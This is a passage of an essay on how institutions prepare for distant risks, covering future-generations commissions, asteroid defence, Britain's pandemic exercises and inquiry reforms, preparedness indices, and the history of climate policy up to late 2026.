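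Several legislatures have set up bodies to look beyond the next election, with very different results.

| Body | Active | Main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | Study technologies for Congress | Congress stopped its funding |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Demand information and comment on bills | Parliament appointed no successor, then abolished it in 2010 |
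| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | Investigate complaints and challenge harmful projects | A new constitutional order reduced it to a deputy's post |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Review public bodies and make recommendations | Still operating |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Answer the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |

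The Office of Technology Assessment had many of the features that an institution's founders would want. A statute created it, a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats governed it, and it produced about 750 studies. The office cost about $22 million a year, and supporters credited one review, of the Social Security Administration's plans for new computers, with saving $368 million.

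Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. Some complained that the Office of Technology Assessment's studies took too long, often more than a year, and some suspected bias, partly because of its sceptical work on missile defence. Committee chairs had requested many of the studies, and in the House those chairs had been Democrats for forty years, so the new majority had less reason to value the office's work. The office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so it still has a legal basis but no money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken on some of the same work.

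Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from the government and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill. Near the end of a parliamentary session, even a short delay could stop a bill, so ministers had a reason to negotiate. This power also annoyed legislators, who complained about interference and cost. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, they could end the work by leaving the post empty.

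The Hungarian commissioner had stronger legal tools and a staff of about 35. Sándor Fülöp, the only person to hold the post in its original form, investigated complaints and opposed projects such as a straw-burning power plant near the Tokaj wine region. In 2012 a new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office, which the government presented as simplification. A deputy still looks after the interests of future generations, but depends on the chief ombudsman to use the office's main powers.

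The Welsh commissioner cannot block decisions, but a 2015 act requires public bodies to publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and give reasons if they do not follow them. A similar duty supports the UK's Climate Change Committee. The best-known case is a motorway around Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister said he would have refused it on cost alone, so it is unclear how much Howe's opposition mattered. That same year, a High Court judge rejected a challenge to a school closure and described the act's main duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

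Finland's committee consists of 17 members of parliament. The government must send parliament a report on the future once each term, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee rarely handles legislation, and its effect on policy is hard to trace. But its members would have a vote on any proposal to abolish it, and each new parliament brings in politicians with a personal stake in its work.

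Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the power to delay or obstruct creates enemies. The American office only gave advice, and that did not protect it. Finland's committee and the American office differed most in who felt that the body was theirs. A new institution may benefit from giving legislators from every major party a regular use for its work, even if that takes time away from the distant risk.

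### Planetary defence

Astronomers have built a lasting capability to find dangerous asteroids without a modern catastrophe to justify it. The closest event was in February 2013, when an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured about 1,500 people.

The programme grew around measurable targets. In 1998, four years after fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across within ten years. Astronomers met that target a few years late. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. The US National Research Council warned in 2010 that the government had not provided the money to meet the deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found only about 45% of an estimated 25,000. The missed target was still useful, because advocates could show Congress how far behind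 the search was.

NASA's budget for planetary defense rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 and $150 million in 2019. By the mid-2020s NASA was planning for roughly $250–300 million a year, about 1% of its total budget. Most of that pays for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA has committed to launching by June 2028. Congress still votes on the money each year. The White House proposed cutting NASA's 2026 science budget by nearly half and ending a mission to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029, but keeping NEO Surveyor. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026.

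NASA has also tested a response. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. To succeed, the test had to change Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by at least 73 seconds, and it shortened the orbit by 33 minutes. Material thrown off by the collision made the push several times stronger than the spacecraft's momentum alone would have. Other asteroids may react differently, so the European Space Agency sent its Hera probe in 2024 to examine the result.

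DART also shows why a response needs a long lead time. It changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. For an asteroid on course for Earth, the shift in position is roughly:

shift ≈ 3 × change in speed × time before impact

A small change in an asteroid's speed also alters its orbit around the Sun, which makes it drift about three times as far as the change in speed alone would carry it. A push the size of DART's would move the asteroid by about 2,600 kilometres if made ten years before impact, but by only 260 if made one year before. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a late mission might need a much heavier spacecraft, or several.

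The system faced a real alarm after a telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Early measurements suggested it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Space agencies had already agreed to issue a warning if the chance of impact passed 1%. It passed 1% in late January 2025, and the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first notification of this kind within days. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. More observations then narrowed the asteroid's possible path, and within a week the chance was close to zero.

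This was a correct use of the trigger, although the asteroid was never going to hit. Astronomers published each estimate, explained that it might rise before it fell, and booked time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the object. They were also lucky to get an answer quickly, because the asteroid was about to fade from view until 2028. DART took a little over five years from the start of preliminary design to impact, so a government that waited until 2028 for better data would have had too little time to repeat that mission before December 2032.

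Planetary defence has advantages that work on other risks lacks. Its staff search the sky every clear night, their discoveries interest other scientists, and no industry loses money when they succeed. Founders of other institutions can copy its regular work and public targets more easily than its lack of opponents.

### How to test readiness

Different tests find different faults. A discussion around a table is cheap and shows whether people know who makes each decision. In a command-post exercise, officials must make those decisions under time pressure and with incomplete information. Only a live drill can show whether laboratories, radios or flood gates work.

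An exercise's assumptions matter as much as its format. In an international asteroid exercise in 2021, participants had six months' warning of an impact and concluded that no spacecraft could be ready in time. An American exercise in 2024 gave participants 14 years' warning and a 72% chance of impact, so the hard question was whether to pay for a mission before anyone was certain. An agency that tests only one of these situations could set the wrong priorities.

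Organisers of a drill should decide beforehand what counts as failure. Suppose a laboratory network that handles 500 tests a day must reach 50,000 within four weeks. That hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so capacity must double about every 4.2 days. A full rehearsal would be expensive, but a drill could check whether the network can go from 500 to 2,000 in the first eight or nine days. If staff need a month to do that, the plan has failed.

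Somebody then has to repair what the test exposed. Britain ran many pandemic exercises before Covid-19, and this was where its system was weakest.

### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

The Department of Health published Britain's only pandemic strategy in 2011, for influenza. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that meant:

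67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

Planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. They assumed stopping a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so they planned for hospitals, mortuaries and staff shortages and did not consider suppression. Suppression means cutting infections enough to reverse the spread. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that failing to plan for it was a worse error than preparing for flu instead of a coronavirus. Hallett also criticises the strategy for paying too little attention to the economic and social effects of the response.

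Officials had a separate programme for rare and dangerous infections, which included testing, tracing contacts and isolating patients, but they had designed it for a few hundred cases at most. No one asked how to expand it for a disease that spread as widely as flu.

In February 2016, Exercise Alice tested the British response to MERS, a coronavirus that had caused a serious outbreak in South Korea the year before. The recommendations included a briefing on the South Korean response and a plan for quarantine. Officials made nobody responsible for carrying out the recommendations, and completed neither of these two. South Korea, meanwhile, built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used it in January 2020.

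Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. Over three days, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons responded to an imaginary flu pandemic in its seventh week, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. They were particularly concerned about social care, because hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into a care system that had no room for them.

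| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A ministerial committee discusses pandemic flu and asks for work on more radical ways to slow transmission. It never meets again |
| March 2017 | Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose work plan omits those measures |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the programme lacks staff and money |
| April 2018 | Two ministers report good progress and put back the next update to 2019 |
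| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, with Covid-19 already spreading in China |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are still incomplete |

Many of the missing staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers told the Inquiry that this work also helped in the pandemic, because it had given departments about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy and had improved stocks of medicines. Hallett accepts some of this, but points out that the board was going to miss its 2018 deadline anyway. The board did finish a draft pandemic bill, which gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

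Secrecy made the delay easier to miss. Only 8 of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022. Care homes and nurses could not press the government to act on findings they had never seen.

Hallett concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if the government had acted on its past exercises. This is convincing for the whole series, which had repeatedly raised testing, isolation and border controls, but it would be less convincing for Cygnus alone. Exercises can expose a weak plan but seldom a bad assumption that their designers share. Cygnus began seven weeks into a flu pandemic and did not test whether anyone could stop the virus, so a government that completed all 22 lessons would have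 had more room in care homes but still no system for mass testing.

### The reforms and Exercise Pegasus

In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made ten recommendations, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that the Inquiry's chair, Hallett, considered an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness the most important of the ten.

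Ministers declined to create it. Their July 2025 update instead promises panels of outside experts to examine plans for one major risk after another (UK Government, 2025). The government has undertaken to publish the panels' conclusions, except for classified material. The panels were due to start in April 2026. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 but was still preparing to launch the full programme in July 2026. Panels are cheaper than a new agency and can bring in specialists for each risk. However, the department whose plans they examine also convenes them, and a later government could end them without a vote in Parliament.

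The government did hold the exercise. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes Exercise Pegasus as the largest non-military national exercise in the country's history. Thousands of people from all four nations practised responding to a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The three main days, in September and October 2025, covered the disease's emergence, its containment and efforts to limit the harm, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for the following summer. Pegasus therefore tested the early stage that Cygnus had skipped, with a disease that was neither flu nor a coronavirus.

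Few results have been published so far. The Department of Health and Social Care included early findings in its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), issued in March to replace the 2011 plan. Officials had tested a draft response plan for respiratory diseases during the exercise and were revising it. They concluded that the government needed access to a wider range of scientific advisers and that the four nations had to work closely together. The published findings do not show how quickly laboratories expanded or which departments' plans failed.

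A full report should answer some of those questions. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so the Inquiry's three-month limit would have required a report by early February 2026. The government had said it might need up to 12 months, and later promised the report for winter 2026. The government can reasonably argue that the exercise did not end until the recovery phase. But it could have published findings on the first three phases separately, while the people who took part were still in their jobs.

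The new strategy is a clear improvement. It covers five routes of transmission, including touch and insect bites, and aims to contain an outbreak early. It has about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period, but the government has not decided on funding after that. A new biosecurity centre in Essex will not be fully operational until 2038, so several more governments will have to keep funding it.

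### The dispute over the Global Health Security Index

Before Covid-19, Britain looked well prepared to outsiders too. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both then suffered heavy losses. By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths linked to the disease.

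Early studies found the index a poor guide to how countries would fare against COVID-19. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that among 36 wealthy countries, a high score did not predict a good result in the first months of the pandemic. In *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) reported on 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age and income, they found no significant link between index scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died.

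Trust predicted infections better. The Lancet study estimated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if every country had Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40% fewer if every country had Denmark's level of trust between people. These figures come from comparing countries at one time, so they cannot show that raising trust would have had that effect.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to high-scoring countries, which tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely. They used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that a country failed to record as Covid-19, and calculated:

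mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from the country's age structure

Suppose a country with an old population has 1,500 excess deaths per million people when 2,000 would be expected from its age structure, and a country with a young population has 450 when 300 would be expected. The older country's excess death rate is more than three times as high, but its ratio of actual to expected excess deaths is 0.75, compared with 1.5 for the younger country. After adjusting for income, countries with higher index scores tended to have lower mortality on this measure (coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08).

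That result depends on one set of death estimates. The link did not reappear when the team used figures from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had also helped lead the index. The analysis could still be correct, and it was clearly right to adjust for age, but the evidence is too fragile to show that the index works.

It is also too weak to show that preparation is useless. The index relied on public information about what a country had, such as laboratories, laws and plans. Britain had a published pandemic strategy, but its government largely abandoned it within weeks. Planners can use such an index to find missing laboratories or laws, but they need drills to test whether existing ones work.

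### Signs that an institution has become a shell

An institution can keep its name, website and legal duties long after it has lost the ability to do its job. Legislators and funders can check for this before an emergency.

Vacancies are the easiest sign to see, but the overall vacancy rate can be misleading. From January 2017 to March 2022, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases. Its staff kept preparing cases, and about 3,800 piled up. A single vacancy matters more than a dozen others if nobody else can sign an order or run a critical machine. Auditors should ask who holds each essential power or skill, and who would take over if that person left tomorrow.

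Unused powers are harder to interpret. During Covid-19, British ministers did not use the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, because they relied on public health law and the new Coronavirus Act. A regulator may also leave a power unused because companies comply to avoid it. Disuse is worrying when officials no longer know how to use the power. An exercise can reveal this if it requires them to draft the order, clear it with lawyers and deliver it. It can also show whether they are fast enough to help in an emergency that lasts only three days.

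The number of completed recommendations is a poor measure of progress, since officials can finish the easy ones first. After Cygnus, the draft bill was ready but the expansion of social care was not. Reviewers can learn more by asking how old the most important open recommendation is, who is responsible for it, and what evidence would justify closing it. Someone outside the department should check that evidence, because an official who has written a new plan may sincerely believe the problem is solved even if no one has hired more nurses or bought more beds.

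Inflation can also shrink a budget that nobody votes to cut. If a budget stays at £10 million for ten years while prices rise by 3% a year, it buys about a quarter less at the end. Managers often protect salaries and cut training, travel and exercises instead, so staff numbers may hold steady while skills decline.

Some of these checks take one telephone call. A call in October 2019 would have shown that the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had not met for eleven months.

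## What was done about climate change, and when

Scientists have tracked atmospheric carbon dioxide, the main cause of climate change, since 1958. This makes climate change the longest available test of whether early warning leads to preparation. The main climate institutions were created about thirty years later. Binding policy has been uneven, and global emissions have still not clearly peaked.

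The table gives carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), fossil emissions in billions of tonnes a year, and warming since the late nineteenth century. The warming figures are approximate and smooth out unusually hot or cold years.

| Year | Step | Kind of step | CO₂ (ppm) | Fossil CO₂ (billion tonnes) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Measurements begin at Mauna Loa | Knowledge | 315 | 8 | 0.3 |
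| 1965 | Scientific advisers warn President Johnson | Knowledge | 320 | 11 | 0.3 |
| 1979 | Charney report | Knowledge | 337 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 1988 | Two UN agencies set up the IPCC | Institution | 352 | 22 | 0.6 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Institution | 356 | 23 | 0.6 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Binding policy | 364 | 24 | 0.7 |
| 2008 | British Climate Change Act | Binding policy | 386 | 32 | 0.9 |
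| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Partly binding policy | 400 | 35 | 1.1 |
| Latest | | Results | 427 (2025) | 38 (2026) | 1.4 |

Fossil emissions have risen by about 70% since governments signed the convention. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that they are projected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. But emissions from deforestation and peat fires grew, so total carbon dioxide emissions rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. The first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. Reuters' *2026 set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026) reports that the full year will almost certainly exceed 1.5°C, as 2024 did.

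### What scientists knew by 1979

Charles Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii in March 1958. Within a few years he could show that it was rising every year. Budget cuts interrupted the measurements for several months in 1964, leaving a gap in the record.

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers forecast that carbon dioxide would rise about 25% by 2000 and might cause marked changes in climate. The only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

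The National Academy of Sciences then asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, a quantity called climate sensitivity. In 1979 the group compared results from two teams of modellers, allowed for error, and estimated 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The IPCC's most recent assessment, from 2021, gives the same best estimate and a likely range of 2.5–4°C.

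Each doubling of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect, so the eventual warming from any increase is:

warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

Carbon dioxide is now 53% above its level in 1750, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026), which is about 0.61 doublings (log₂ 1.53). At that level, Charney's range implies 0.9–2.8°C of eventual warming, and the 2021 range implies 1.5–2.5°C. Other greenhouse gases add to this warming, and air pollution offsets some of it.

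In the 42 years after Charney's 1979 report, research ruled out the lowest estimates of warming but did not change the central estimate. A government that had waited all that time for a better estimate would have learned little that changed the case for cutting emissions. The report's foreword had warned that, because the oceans delay warming, "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

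Scientists understood the mechanism of warming decades before anyone could see the harm, so politicians did have one respectable reason for doubt. In 1979 the warming was still too small to distinguish from natural variation, and the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995.

### The IPCC and shared measurement

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Volunteer scientists review published research for the panel, which does none of its own, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This approval process makes the wording cautious, but it also makes it awkward for a government to reject findings that its own delegates accepted.

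The IPCC is probably the clearest case of an institution that proved useful because it was built early. Negotiators from rival countries argue about who should pay and how fast to act, but they mostly use the same temperature records, emissions inventories and carbon budgets. The panel also costs very little. Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya* puts the average American contribution under President Biden at $1.7 million a year.

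### Three agreements with little enforcement

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The Senate approved it unanimously. The convention created annual meetings and a duty to report emissions, but rich countries were only asked to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

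The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went further by setting binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. It took effect in 2005. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada ratified it but was far from meeting its target when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and it faced no penalty. The countries that stayed complied, though some bought credits from abroad and others benefited from the collapse of Soviet-era industry.

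Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit a climate plan but chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. These terms brought in China, India and, for a time, the United States, none of which had a binding target under the Kyoto Protocol. But the targets countries chose were together too weak to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

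Fossil fuel companies worked to keep climate policy weak. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened, and found that most were accurate. But in public, the company emphasised uncertainty. From 1989, the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, coal, car and other companies, campaigned against mandatory emissions cuts.

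Climate policy faced obstacles besides lobbying. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries alone. Its objection to exempting China had some merit, since China later became the largest emitter. Voters also reward politicians less for preventing disasters than for providing relief afterward, and the benefits of preventing climate change would go mostly to foreigners and to people not yet born.

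### Britain's carbon budgets and its neglected adaptation plans

Britain tried to solve the enforcement problem at home. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on carbon budgets, which limit the country's total emissions over five-year periods. Parliament has to set each budget about twelve years before it begins, so a company planning a power station knows the limit it will face. The budget for 2033–37 became law in 2021.

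Britain met its first three carbon budgets under the Climate Change Act, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. Its last coal power station closed that September. The Act was only part of the reason, because the 2008 recession made the early budgets easy to meet and gas had begun to replace coal in the 1990s.

But the Act gave outsiders a way to challenge the government. In 2022 the High Court ruled that ministers had approved a net-zero strategy without enough detail about how it would meet the budgets. In 2024 the court found the replacement plan unlawful too, and both times ministers had to write a better one.

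The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 also covers adaptation, meaning preparation for a warmer climate, but it has achieved much less there than in cutting emissions. It requires the government to assess climate risks every five years and publish a programme in response. In April 2025 the Climate Change Committee examined 46 outcomes the country needs, such as reliable water supplies and hospitals that stay cool, and did not rate delivery as good for any of them. About 6.3 million properties in England are already at risk of flooding, and the Environment Agency expects about 8 million to be at risk by mid-century.

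In October 2025, 17 years after the UK's Climate Change Act, the Climate Change Committee advised ministers, at their request, to prepare for at least 2°C of global warming by 2050. The Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan has used dated decisions and measured triggers since 2012, but most public services have no comparable plan.

The two halves of the Act diverged because a judge can compare a plan with the number in a carbon budget, while the law leaves ministers wide discretion over their adaptation objectives. Because of that discretion, the High Court ruled for the government when campaigners challenged the adaptation programme in 2024. Adaptation is harder to reduce to one number, but Parliament could still set specific standards, such as a maximum temperature for hospital wards.

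### How early support made solar power cheap

Solar power is the best evidence that early spending can change what is possible later. A solar module cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, according to inflation-adjusted figures compiled by Our World in Data. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from large new solar plants cost 41.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024.

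Several governments in turn paid to develop solar power. The United States bought panels for satellites and, after the 1973 oil crisis, funded research. Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s, and in 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed panel owners about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers then expanded to supply the German market and drove prices down.

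The price of a module has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total production has doubled:

price after *n* doublings = starting price × 0.8^*n*

The world's solar capacity doubled ten times between 2000 and 2022, from about 1 gigawatt to more than 1,000. Ten doublings would cut the price by 89%. The first doubling required only one more gigawatt, and the last required about 500. Early buyers paid far more per panel, but they could lower prices across the industry by buying very few panels.

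Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 into improvements such as cheaper silicon, more efficient cells and larger factories. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. German electricity customers paid for some of this support through a surcharge for renewable power, which peaked at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017.

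Growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles avoided about 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2026, two-thirds of what rising energy demand would otherwise have added, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Budget, attributes about half of the small fall in fossil emissions in 2026 to the war in Iran, and does not rule out a rebound in 2027. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) reports that earlier dips, such as those of 1974 and 2009, all reversed.

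### Why the ozone treaty came faster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, in September 1987. The Kyoto Protocol was adopted 18 years after Charney's report and took effect eight years after that.

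British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which alarmed the public. Researchers had not firmly established that CFCs caused the hole when negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol, but governments acted because the mechanism was plausible and the threat of skin cancer was serious.

Phasing out CFCs was much easier than replacing fossil fuels. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986 as it worked on substitutes. Most consumers would hardly notice the change. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and some governments depend on selling them.

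The treaty's design also helped. It first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs, but members could tighten it as substitutes improved. By 1992 they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members pay for the switch. Climate negotiators copied the idea of starting modestly and tightening later, but not the trade restrictions.

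Even after this success, the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not return to its 1980 condition until about 2066. The recovery would have taken even longer if governments had waited for proof of widespread harm.

### Where climate institutions stand in December 2026

The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said instead that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU had then objected to provisions on trade.

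Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items, including carbon markets and rules for the Adaptation Fund. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports only about $50 million in pledges to that fund, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029. Countries had promised the year before to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but could not agree on a baseline. Tripling $26 billion gives $78 billion and tripling $40 billion gives $120 billion, so without a baseline nobody can tell whether countries have kept the promise.

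The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. It remains a party to the 1992 convention until 27 February 2027, according to the UN's formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). No other country has moved to leave the convention.

President Trump also announced in January that the United States would leave the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026) reports that in October members failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next assessment, and also failed to agree on a budget. They settled the 2027 budget on 4 December but postponed the timetable decision until their next in-person meeting, in March 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

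That delay matters because countries will review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said that all the reports could be ready for the review only if members agreed a timetable by the end of 2026. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time, which they say would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part. Small island states and many rich countries want the findings in time for the review. A few governments can delay the reports because the panel decides by consensus, which is also what gives the reports their authority.

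### How quickly capacity can be lost

The United States took more than sixty years to build its climate capacity, and much of it became vulnerable within one year. *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that the administration closed the State Department's climate office and, for the first time, withheld national emissions data from the UN. The administration is also moving to end the programme under which thousands of American factories and power stations report their emissions. An IPCC author told the Hindustan Times that the United States had shut the unit supporting its part of the next assessment (*US skips key climate meet, fanning fears it will ditch UN framework*).

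In April 2025 the administration dismissed the scientists writing the next national climate assessment. It then proposed to abolish the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the Mauna Loa observatory, but Congress kept the office's funding in January 2026.

Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others.

| Capacity | How quickly it can go | How quickly it can return |
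|---|---|---|
| Membership of the Paris Agreement | One year after notice | 30 days after rejoining |
| Membership of the 1992 convention | One year after notice | 90 days, unless the Senate has to vote again |
| Emissions reporting | One missed deadline | A year or two, with gaps in the data |
| An atmospheric record | One day | Measurements can restart, but missing ones are lost |
| A team of experienced scientists | Months | Often ten years or more |

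The items in the last two rows deserve the most protection, though diplomats and newspapers focus more on the first two. Duplication helps protect them. Scripps still takes its own measurements at Mauna Loa alongside the government's, and many other countries run stations. When Mauna Loa erupted in 2022 and cut the observatory's power, scientists resumed sampling on a neighbouring mountain within days.

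Other countries have kept the treaties going without the United States, and no government can undo the fall in solar prices. National laws are less secure. A simple majority in Parliament could repeal Britain's Climate Change Act, and the Conservative Party, which supported the Act in 2008, promised in October 2025 to do so if it returned to power.

### Did the early warning fail?

One reading is that governments knew enough by 1979 and wasted the time they had. More than half of all fossil carbon dioxide emissions have occurred since 1990. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for COP31 that countries never adopted, acknowledged that rich countries had not cut their emissions by 25–40% by 2020, as the IPCC had indicated they needed to.

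By a rough calculation, if the world had held fossil emissions at their 1992 level of 23 billion tonnes a year, it would have released about 300 billion tonnes less by now. This would have avoided a little over 0.1°C of warming so far. The larger benefit would have been more time before warming passes 1.5°C. Researchers estimate that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before then, which is about three and a half years at the current rate. With 450 billion tonnes left and lower annual emissions, the world would have had about 16 years.

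The second reading is that the warning worked slowly. The UNFCCC draft credits the Paris Agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, on some projections, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans. That overstates the progress, because it compares a pessimistic forecast of what countries would do with an optimistic reading of what they have promised. UNEP put expected warming at 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Its latest report puts it at 5°F (about 2.8°C) on current policies, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*.

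A fairer estimate is that projected warming has fallen by 0.2–0.7°C, though not all of this reflects real progress. Part of the drop from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports came from changes in method, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025). Still, growth in fossil emissions slowed from nearly 3% a year in the 2000s to 0.9% a year in the past decade. Forty countries cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, up from 22 in the decade before.

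Climate warnings do not account for all of that either. Governments first paid for solar research largely because they feared oil shortages, and China built its solar factories for export. But the German law that created the first mass market for solar power was partly a climate policy, and by then the IPCC had finished or begun three assessments that could justify it.

The second reading is right that early warning built capacity. It produced reliable measurements, a trusted process for assessing them and, with help from other motives, a cheap alternative to coal. But the first reading is right that warning did not persuade governments to burn much less fuel while the alternative was expensive. Countries began to cut emissions on a large scale once doing so cost less. This suggests that spending on solar power in the 1980s, when governments let research budgets shrink after oil prices fell,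 might have achieved more than another decade of negotiation over targets.

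## What was done about AI, and how it compares with climate change

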